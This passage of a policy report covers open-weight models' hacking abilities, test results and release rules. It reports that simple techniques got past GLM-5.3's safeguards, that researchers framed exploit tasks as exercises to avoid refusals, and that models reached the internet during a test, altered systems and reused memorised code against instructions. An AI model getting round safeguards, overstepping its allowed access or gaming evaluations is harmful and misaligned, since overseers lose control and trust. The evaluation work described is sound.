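In mathematics, every model scores close to the maximum, so no gap is visible. Mythos Preview scored almost twice as high as GLM-5.2 on PortBench, which CAISI has kept private so that nobody can train on it.

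CAISI ran the closed models with their outside filters switched off. That is the right way to measure what a model can do, but a member of the public who asks GPT-5.5 for help with an attack will get less help than the unfiltered model could give. GLM-5.2's only safeguard is its own refusals. It refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose, but none of the ten ExploitBench tasks, which state no such purpose. For someone who wants to attack a company, the practical gap between open and closed models may therefore be much smaller than the measured one.

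Two weeks after CAISI finished that report, the two institutes published a joint test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, shortly before its weights were due to be released. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the best closed models. In the simulated network attack, it reached step 17 on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven.

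On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. The leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. On average, those models gained full control of the target on 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so on none.

The Decoder offers an explanation. A US official had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on an Anthropic model's answers. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would have contained little about hacking. If this is right, filters on closed models also slow the spread of hacking skills through distillation. But they don't stop a model from learning those skills through reinforcement learning, which doesn't require another model's answers.

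### Why the estimates differ

The British and American institutes both put GLM-5.2 four months behind closed models on short hacking tasks. The lag is six months for overall ability and almost seven for a long network attack. Real attacks usually take many steps, so the network attack figure may be more relevant, though it rests on less evidence.

The joint test looks more reassuring because it measures how many months open models trail, not how much lower they score. A lag of four months means that GLM-5.2 equalled closed models from February. It doesn't show how far the best closed models had advanced since then, and they had advanced a long way in April. By July, a model could be a few months behind and still score less than half as much as the leaders on ExploitBench. Nobody could yet say how many months that gap amounted to, because no open model had closed it. Z.ai closed much of it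 in August.

### What Z.ai announced in August

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, says the model uses the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". The table shows Z.ai's own scores. CyberGym tests whether a model can find known flaws in software. ExploitGym counts how many of 869 attacks a model completes within two hours.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
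|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2 | 84.5 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| ExploitBench | 24.4 | 54.4 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| ExploitGym | 29 | 105 | 181 | 216 |

GLM-5.3 had caught up at finding flaws but was still clearly behind at exploiting them. Japan's AI Safety Institute later confirmed the main change, measuring the new model's ability to develop attack code at more than twice that of GLM-5.2 (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026).

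Z.ai deliberately let the model practise hacking tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. The DeepLearning.AI article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Z.ai rewarded the model for finding flaws, and that the model's skill at exploiting them grew beyond what the company had aimed for. Z.ai says the hacking skill developed faster than expected and calls it "emergent", which is only partly accurate given this training.

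Z.ai decided to hold back the weights for about two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. Selected security partners could use the model during that time. The journalists Baptista and Chen list the safeguards as screening of risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training comes with the weights, and Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people would change or use the model after release. It defended the release by arguing that small security teams and developers of open-source software also need strong tools and shouldn't depend on a few closed developers.

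On August 17, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to the announcement and warned that open models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai, and its own models had broken into Hugging Face a few weeks earlier. Neither fact makes his prediction wrong, but he made it before outsiders had tested the released weights.

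### Tests of the released model

Z.ai had published GLM-5.3's weights by early September. On September 17, CAISI rated it the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Anthropic's report followed on September 29, and *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives its main figures. GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. On a second set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 percent of cases and Mythos Preview in 6 percent, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 succeeded in none.

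These differences are small enough to be due to chance, so on this evidence GLM-5.3 had matched Mythos Preview about four months after Anthropic announced it. That gap is at the short end of UK AISI's range. The result also answers the question UK AISI had left open in July, at least for this kind of task.

The two models differ more in their safeguards. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The same techniques all failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Vonk, who usually argues for running models on one's own machine, estimates that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs about $1,200. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison because it sells access to the Claude models.

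The security company Irregular found a longer lag when it tested GLM-5.3's released weights on 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused nothing and completed three scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. Irregular had seen similar progress in closed models starting with GPT-5.2, which came out eight months before GLM-5.3. This comparison is looser than matching scores, but like the British network test, it involves long attacks with many dependent steps. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) adds that GLM-5.3 still trails the leading closed models.

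Irregular also found a reason to doubt some test scores. When it planted flaws in open-source programs, code that the model remembered from training contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs it examined. A model that remembers the original program can spot what has changed without much skill at finding flaws. In other tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced remembered code even though Irregular had forbidden it. Closed models have used remembered code too, so this inflates scores for both open and closed models, and its effect on the gap is unclear.

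### Who else could have trained this

GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, two months before Z.ai announced what could be done with that base through further training. Anyone who judged the model's risk by its hacking scores on release day would have missed most of that risk. The same is true of a base model released without any post-training, because its risk includes whatever other people can train into it.

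In 2025, OpenAI gave gpt-oss extra hacking training and found that it made little difference, which suggested that others couldn't add much hacking ability either. But models later became better at long tasks, and Z.ai trained on a much larger scale than OpenAI had in its small test. Such an experiment shows only what one amount of training adds to one model, so developers would have to repeat it as models and methods improve.

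Some of what Z.ai used is public. The software it used for reinforcement learning is open source, according to SemiAnalysis, and many published recipes describe the general method. The method also suits hacking well, since a program can often check whether an attack worked.

The training tasks are much harder to get. Z.ai needed more simulated workspaces than its developers could build, so it had AI agents build some of them and, for some tasks, write the reward signals too. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that a separate grading agent checked this work, first testing whether each task was solvable. Its verdicts counted only if it accepted a correct solution and rejected an untouched or unfinished one. Z.ai has not disclosed the training data specific to GLM-5.3.

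Computing power is the other barrier. Storing the model's 753 billion weights at just one byte each takes six of the 141-gigabyte processors mentioned earlier, and training needs several times as much memory as running the model. Even Amazon's team ran out of its computing budget when it trained the much smaller Rufus-Air on software work. Z.ai has not said what its own training cost.

Starting from GLM-5.2's weights, a government agency or a large company could probably have repeated the work. A criminal group would have found it far harder, but now it can download the result. Releasing a base model but not the finished one holds back fairly little in mathematics. It would have held back a good deal in hacking in 2026, because the finished model contains the part of the work that most attackers couldn't do. This protection will weaken if AI agents make training tasks cheap for everyone to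 produce.

Groups that follow open recipes may also teach hacking skill without meaning to, because they train models to repair software and use the command line, and hacking draws on the same skills. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on both hacking and ordinary programming tasks, so it's unclear how much of the model's hacking skill came from the programming tasks. A group could find out for its own model by running a hacking test before and after the software training stage.

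### Attacks and repairs since the release

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that monitoring, more than lack of access, had deterred attackers from using AI agents. An attacker who used a hosted model risked exposing their methods and targets to its developer. Saxe considers GLM-5.2 the first open model good enough at long tasks to let attackers avoid that risk.

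There is little public evidence of such attacks. In the week of Z.ai's announcement, researchers at the company Dream reported that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. GLM-5.3's weights were not yet public, and an open-source agent can run on a closed model, so the case doesn't show that the attacker used an open-weight model.

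Lambert, the post-training researcher, replied to Anthropic on October 6. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, summarizes his argument that the case for banning open models had weakened because, more than a month after the release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. The model card shows about 410,000 downloads in a single month, so the lack of a known disaster is some evidence against the view that a capable open model leads to serious, visible attacks within weeks.

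The lack of known attacks is weaker evidence, because victims usually can't tell which model, if any, planned an intrusion. Hugging Face found out only because OpenAI came forward. After serious software flaws came to light in October, Lambert himself asked whether he had been wrong.

Browser makers often publish the code of a security fix some time before users receive it, which gives attackers a hint about the flaw. In an experiment by the research group Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 used such hints to break all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, according to *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026). In each case, visiting a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the visitor's computer. The researchers presented the task as a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards, including Z.ai's own, stopped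 them.

Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but the researchers spent over $100,000 on Firefox in total, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. They spent about as much on Chrome and never succeeded. An amateur with $1,000 therefore probably could not have done this from scratch in October, but an organized group could have. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open models help attackers or defenders more overall.

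Defenders have more results to show so far. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them of critical or high severity, including some in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software. It also offers to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in. Ament and colleagues told Mozilla about a previously unknown flaw they had used in their attacks on the most recent Firefox versions, and Mozilla fixed it on October 27.

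The closed route has so far produced a higher count of flaws, 10,000 from Glasswing against 2,400 from Z.ai, although Anthropic and Z.ai may count differently. Neither figure shows how many of the flaws are now fixed on users' machines. The Firefox experiment suggests that getting fixes to users quickly matters most, because every published fix also helps attackers until users install it. Ament and colleagues advise software makers to keep fixes private until the fixes are ready to ship. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, but GLM-5.3's fastest attack on Firefox took 12 hours.

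## Release decisions and laws

Developers have several options between releasing a model fully and not releasing it at all. They can delay release, as Z.ai did when it waited about two weeks before publishing GLM-5.3's weights. They can also limit a model to approved users, restrict its use by licence, publish a weaker model, or publish only the data and code. *Beyond the Binary* proposes release in tiers, with developers having to show that a model is safer before they release it more openly. Most developers currently decide for themselves, and governments disagree about how much to require.

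### Options between full release and none

A developer that first offers a model through its own service can look for dangerous abilities while it can still withhold the weights. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and published the weights on July 27. The British and American institutes were able to run a preliminary hacking test in those eleven days, but some problems take longer to discover. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, which became available to customers on July 9. On August 5, Meta disclosed that the model had reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems.

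The developer can fully enforce such a delay because nobody else has the weights. The developer pays for hosting in the meantime, and users wait longer for a model they can run privately. A delay with a fixed end date does little more than give defenders a head start, unless a bad test result would change the developer's plans.

Limiting a model to vetted partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, reduces the risk from amateurs and criminals for longer. It also shuts out small security teams and independent researchers whom the developer doesn't know or trust. The developer can enforce the limit while partners use a hosted model, because it can close their accounts. Enforcement is much harder once partners hold the weights, as the leak of Meta's first LLaMA model showed. Transformer likens vetted access to the system used for restricted medical databases and says it would need careful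 new design for AI. Identities can also be hard to check. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to keep two models from foreign nationals, the company could not verify nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

A licence can forbid certain uses or users. Meta's Llama licence restricts some commercial use, and Kimi K3's requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. Such terms are effective against companies that have assets and a reputation to lose, but do little to stop a criminal who downloads the weights anonymously. Kimi K3's clause seems designed to protect Moonshot's income more than public safety, and Sharma mentions reports that the company's revenue from paid access has tripled since the release. Restrictions also burden open groups, which must work out whether each model's terms carry over to what they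 build.

Publishing a smaller or older model lowers most misuse risks and needs no outside enforcement, because the stronger weights never leave the developer. Open models trail closed ones by less than a year on hacking tests, so a closed developer that published a year-old model would usually add little to what people can already download. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that American companies keep even their trailing models closed.

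The drawback of this option is that users get a weaker model and may choose a foreign one instead. In a joint report with the House select committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that the United States lacks an open-weight model that can compete with Chinese ones on both price and performance. An old model is also not guaranteed to be safe, because other people can train it further, as Z.ai did to make GLM-5.3.

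The last option is to publish the data and code but withhold the weights. Rozenshtein and Sharma's *Unbundling AI Openness* assesses openness component by component instead of on a single scale, which makes such combinations easier to consider. Outsiders could search the training data for test questions or copyrighted works. An attacker who wanted the finished assistant would have to train it, which took about $2.75 million of processor time for Olmo 3 Think 32B. But a hospital that wants a private model gains almost nothing, and scientists can't experiment on the model itself.

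Published training data is as hard to withdraw as published weights, and some of it is dangerous. For example, if Z.ai had published the tasks that taught GLM-5.3 to hack, it would have given others the scarcest resource for training a model to hack, apart from computing power.

### Testing before release

In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei opposed a ban on open weights. He proposed keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, stopping industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Only the tests would determine whether a particular model may be released.

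A testing law would set a threshold of ability or training compute. Developers or a regulator would then test every model above it for hacking, biological and alignment risks before release. Amodei welcomes industry proposals that would entirely exempt less capable models, such as models from startups and universities. That exemption would probably cover most of the open groups described so far.

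The United States had a new safety review programme by August 2026, but MacCarthy reports that it apparently excluded open-weight models. He calls the programme voluntary in name only, because a company that refuses to cooperate risks export controls or other intervention. He also considers the exclusion illogical. Meta planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, and he sees no reason to exempt the new version from the tests that a closed model would face.

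Critics say that testing an open model is pointless because anyone can remove its safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy replies that people can remove safeguards from closed models too, through fine-tuning or distillation. That reply is weak, because the developer of a closed model can monitor fine-tuning or refuse to offer it. A better answer to the critics is to test the most dangerous version of the model that others could make, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The regulator can then find out whether the model is too dangerous without its refusals before the weights are public.

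A failed test also needs a consequence, and MacCarthy wants to ban models that fail. He argues that the US could enforce the ban through download sites such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which would drive dangerous models underground. Some copies would still circulate, as he accepts other illegal goods do. The larger problem is that US law is hard to enforce abroad. He therefore wants every developer that sells to Americans to follow US safety rules, and hopes this would give the US leverage in talks with China. The requirement would not bind a developer willing to give up American customers.

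American constitutional law could also limit such a system. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but still advises building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme. In a 1965 case about Maryland's film licensing law, the Supreme Court ruled that the censor had to decide quickly and justify any ban in court. A similar rule for AI would limit how long a regulator could hold back a model while it studied an uncertain risk.

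### The EU's exemption for open models

The European Union's AI Act has imposed binding duties for new general-purpose AI models, including chat models, since August 2, 2025, but developers don't need approval before a release. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission can fine providers from August 2, 2026.

Open-source models are partly exempt. If the licence is free and open, and the weights, architecture and usage information are public, the provider doesn't need the technical documentation that other providers must prepare for regulators and for companies building on their models. It still needs a policy for complying with copyright law and must publish a summary of its training data.

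The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training used more than $10^{25}$ operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that level. Providers must test these models (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public.

The largest open models are close to the threshold. A common estimate of pretraining compute is six operations per active weight per token. For DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with 49 billion active weights and at least 32 trillion tokens, this gives

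$$6 \times (49 \times 10^{9}) \times (32 \times 10^{12}) \approx 9.4 \times 10^{24}$$

That is just under the threshold, but the Act also counts post-training, so the model could fall above or below it. By the same estimate, Olmo 3 32B used roughly a tenth of the threshold. Compute is a crude measure of danger, since Z.ai more than doubled its model's score for building attacks without training a new base model. The Commission's power to designate individual models therefore matters for models like GLM-5.3.

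Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a licence doesn't qualify for the exemption if it limits commercial use or caps the number of users. Kimi K3's licence probably wouldn't qualify either, because of its clause for large hosting businesses. The guidelines also treat someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Post-training normally uses much less than that. For Olmo 3, it took about a fifth as long as base training.

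### American policy from 2024 to the Chinese models

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, advised the government not to restrict open weights at that time. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions and recommended monitoring the risks and preparing to act if the evidence changed.

In January 2025, the Biden administration introduced an export control on the weights of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains that the control did not cover models that counted as "published", so many open models were exempt, depending on their licences. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May. In August, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios suggested that the government opposed export controls on open-weight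 models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

The arrival of Kimi K3 in July 2026 led US officials to consider restrictions again, this time on Chinese developers. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) describes how Kratsios accused Moonshot of large-scale covert distillation and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. Bessent also mentioned the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organizations that Americans need a licence to supply.

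Much of the action since then has been in Congress. The table draws on Sharma; The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026); Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026); and a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* (2026).

| Measure | What it does or would do | Latest reported status |
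|---|---|---|
| Defence act for 2026 | Removes DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems | Law since December 2025 |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's 2027 defence bill | Bars the Pentagon from using models from ten named Chinese developers, and models derived from them | Proposed, October 2026 |
| China FIREWALL Act | Bars federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them | Introduced October 1, 2026 |
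| Bill on American open models | Promotes American models and publicizes the risks of Chinese ones | Moving through Congress, September 2026 |
| Sanctions or Entity List action over distillation | Restricts dealings with the accused developers | No Entity List action by mid-October 2026 |
| Disclosure rule | Makes American companies reveal which Chinese models they use | Under consideration, November 2026 |

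None of these measures forbids an ordinary American company from downloading a Chinese model. Sharma thinks such a ban might not be lawful, and says this is why every restriction Congress has enacted works through government purchasing. The House committees recommend a similar approach. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists their proposals, which include keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions of critical infrastructure. Suppliers would also have to list the AI components in their products, much as some already list software components.

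A wider ban would be expensive for companies that already depend on these models. According to Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimates that replacing one that is part of a larger system could take six months. Airbnb uses modified Qwen models for about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer, so financial records would be of little help in finding out which companies use which models. Modified and renamed copies are also hard to trace.

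A ban on business use could reduce some risks, such as hidden faults in a model or dependence on a supplier that later changes its terms, but it would do little about deliberate misuse. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that an attacker who breached several large South Korean financial institutions in September and October 2026 used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A rule about which models companies such as DoorDash may use would not have stopped the attacker. The case is stronger evidence of harm than was available in the summer, but it doesn't by itself show that publishing the weights enabled the attack, because DeepSeek also hosts its models.

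The Entity List has a similar limit. Z.ai was already on the list, under its other name Zhipu, when it published GLM-5.3. The listing can make it harder for the company to buy American chips, but it didn't stop Z.ai from releasing the weights or Americans from downloading them.

### Where controls can act once weights are public

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after a developer has lost control of its weights, "but only at the right chokepoints". *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026), also a Lawfare analysis, asks whether anyone could implement a ban on open-weight models. The weights are the worst target for controls, since people can copy them almost for free. Hosting companies and chips are better targets because running a large model takes equipment that is expensive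 and hard to hide.

The US government's one attempt to control a finished model involved closed models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. American law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country, which lawyers call a deemed export. An essay in the Harvard Law Review questioned whether letting someone use a hosted model counts as an export, since the user never receives the weights.

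This order led to Anthropic's shutdown. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) recounts that the administration lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. Cody says the order was hard to sustain while comparable abilities were available elsewhere. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence the day after the order, according to an essay in Lawfare. But GLM-5.2 was still clearly behind the leading closed models at hacking. The better lesson is that a government can switch off a hosted model within hours, even by accident, but cannot do the same to a published one.

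The United States could apply export controls to open weights before publication, but Just Security explains that developers would then have to check who each customer was, which would end open access. Such controls would also do little about misuse inside the United States. They could therefore only prevent an open release, and only by developers under American law.

**Hosts.** Regulating hosting companies would affect people who can download a large model but lack the hardware to run it. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access to models are often best placed to act. A law could require them to filter dangerous requests, keep logs and close the accounts of people who plan attacks. These requirements would reduce privacy and raise costs, which small hosts would find hardest to bear.

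The duty would be easiest to enforce on a company that offers the model as a service, since it handles every request. A company that only rents out machines can't see what a customer runs without inspecting the customer's work. Offshore hosts and people with their own hardware would escape the duty. According to Sharma, the Trump administration considered an order that would have made American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. This would have been a cruder approach, because it would have ignored equally dangerous American models and pushed even harmless users towards hosts abroad.

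Amodei calls chip controls the most direct way to keep authoritarian governments from building more powerful AI than the United States. He argues that they also help against misuse, because they slow the training of models in places American law doesn't reach. Unlike a testing law, chip controls don't need the developer's cooperation.

Chinese companies had kept using advanced American chips by renting computing power in other countries. Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required licences for such chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. The News International's *US chip curbs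 and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) says the same rule has contributed to delays in releasing Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5.

These reports suggest that chip controls can slow open models more than any rule about the weights. But the controls slow useful and dangerous models alike, and they don't affect weights already released. They may also have less effect on post-training, which usually needs far fewer chips than pretraining a new model and was enough to produce GLM-5.3's hacking ability. Open groups in other countries would have fewer new base models and teacher models to use if there were fewer Chinese releases.

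### Openness and control in China

Xi Jinping endorsed "open source and openness" in a speech on July 17, 2026, and some observers took this as a commitment to open weights. Webster notes that Xi next called for ensuring that AI stays secure and controllable. China's generative AI regulation likewise gives equal weight to development and security. Webster concludes that the government wants both and has not decided how to balance them.

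China closely regulates chat models that companies offer as a service within the country, especially for political content. It could also stop its companies from publishing weights, by law or otherwise, and Webster infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Open releases bring China prestige and may bring customers to its cloud companies. They also suit startups with too few chips to serve every user themselves.

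He doubts that fear of dissidents will end this, because the most capable models need expensive hardware, and anyone in China who used one to organize a protest would still have to communicate over networks that the state monitors. He thinks hacking is a more plausible reason for a clampdown, but that the models of July were not yet dangerous enough to cause one. GLM-5.3 was much closer to the best closed models at hacking, and Z.ai still published it in early September. Either officials accept more risk than his reasoning suggests, or they had not yet adjusted their policy.

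Uren and Sharma both mention reports from the summer that Beijing was considering its own export controls on advanced model weights. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee still described restrictions on overseas access as something Beijing had reportedly considered. Such controls would give people outside China some protection from dangerous future models, but they would also cut off foreign companies and open groups that build on Chinese releases, whatever Washington decided.

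### The dispute over distillation

The dispute over Chinese models is largely about how their makers trained them. The House committees say that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which disguise where requests come from, to collect answers from American models. Amodei considers this a way around chip controls, because training on another model's answers, called distillation, takes much less computing power than learning the same abilities from scratch. He thinks it can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones, but not past them.

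Others doubt that distillation matters so much. Uren cites Dean Ball of OpenAI, who doesn't think it can explain Kimi K3's performance, and Lambert, who says newer training methods depend on it less. GLM-5.3 supports Lambert's point, since Z.ai reports large gains from having it practise tasks in controlled environments. Ball's view also carries some weight because his employer would benefit from the opposite conclusion.

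The two sides are closer on policy than their public argument suggests. The July letter published by Nvidia defends distillation in general but proposes dealing with unlawful extraction through "targeted legal and commercial frameworks". Amodei says he proposes the same measure. They may still disagree about what counts as unlawful and how severely governments should respond.

Companies can also protect their models against extraction. Zhou reports that Anthropic introduced new defences in October 2026, including limits on how users can edit a conversation's history and a system for detecting bulk extraction. Anthropic says these defences cut how much reasoning others could extract by 90 to 99 percent, and that it banned tens of thousands of accounts. It also acknowledged lost revenue and possible trouble for legitimate customers. Such defences have little direct effect on most open groups,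 because they mainly use teacher models whose weights and reasoning are public.

A law against training on closed models' answers without permission would affect older public datasets, such as the ChatGPT conversations in ShareGPT. A broader ban covering any other model's answers would affect nearly every current open recipe, including those for Rufus-Air and Olmo 3. Open groups would lose the worked solutions behind much of their recent progress in mathematics. Large companies would be hurt less because they could train their own teacher models.

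Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill shows how lawmakers could affect open groups without meaning to. As Zhou describes it, the section covers "derivative models" whose weights or training outputs derive substantially from a listed developer's model, including through fine-tuning or distillation. Rufus-Air would almost certainly count, because its base comes from Z.ai. An American nonprofit trained the base of Olmo 3 Think from scratch, but the model might still count because Alibaba and DeepSeek models generated most of the answers it learned from. The section would bar such models only from the Pentagon, but the same definition in a general ban would cover much of the American open ecosystem that Congress wants to promote.

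If DeepSeek trained R1 on answers taken unlawfully from an American model, a strict law might also treat every dataset that R1 generated as tainted. The groups that use those datasets could not check whether this had happened, because DeepSeek doesn't publish its training data. A law against the extraction itself, such as running thousands of fake accounts, would avoid this problem and still cover the operations Amodei wants to stop.
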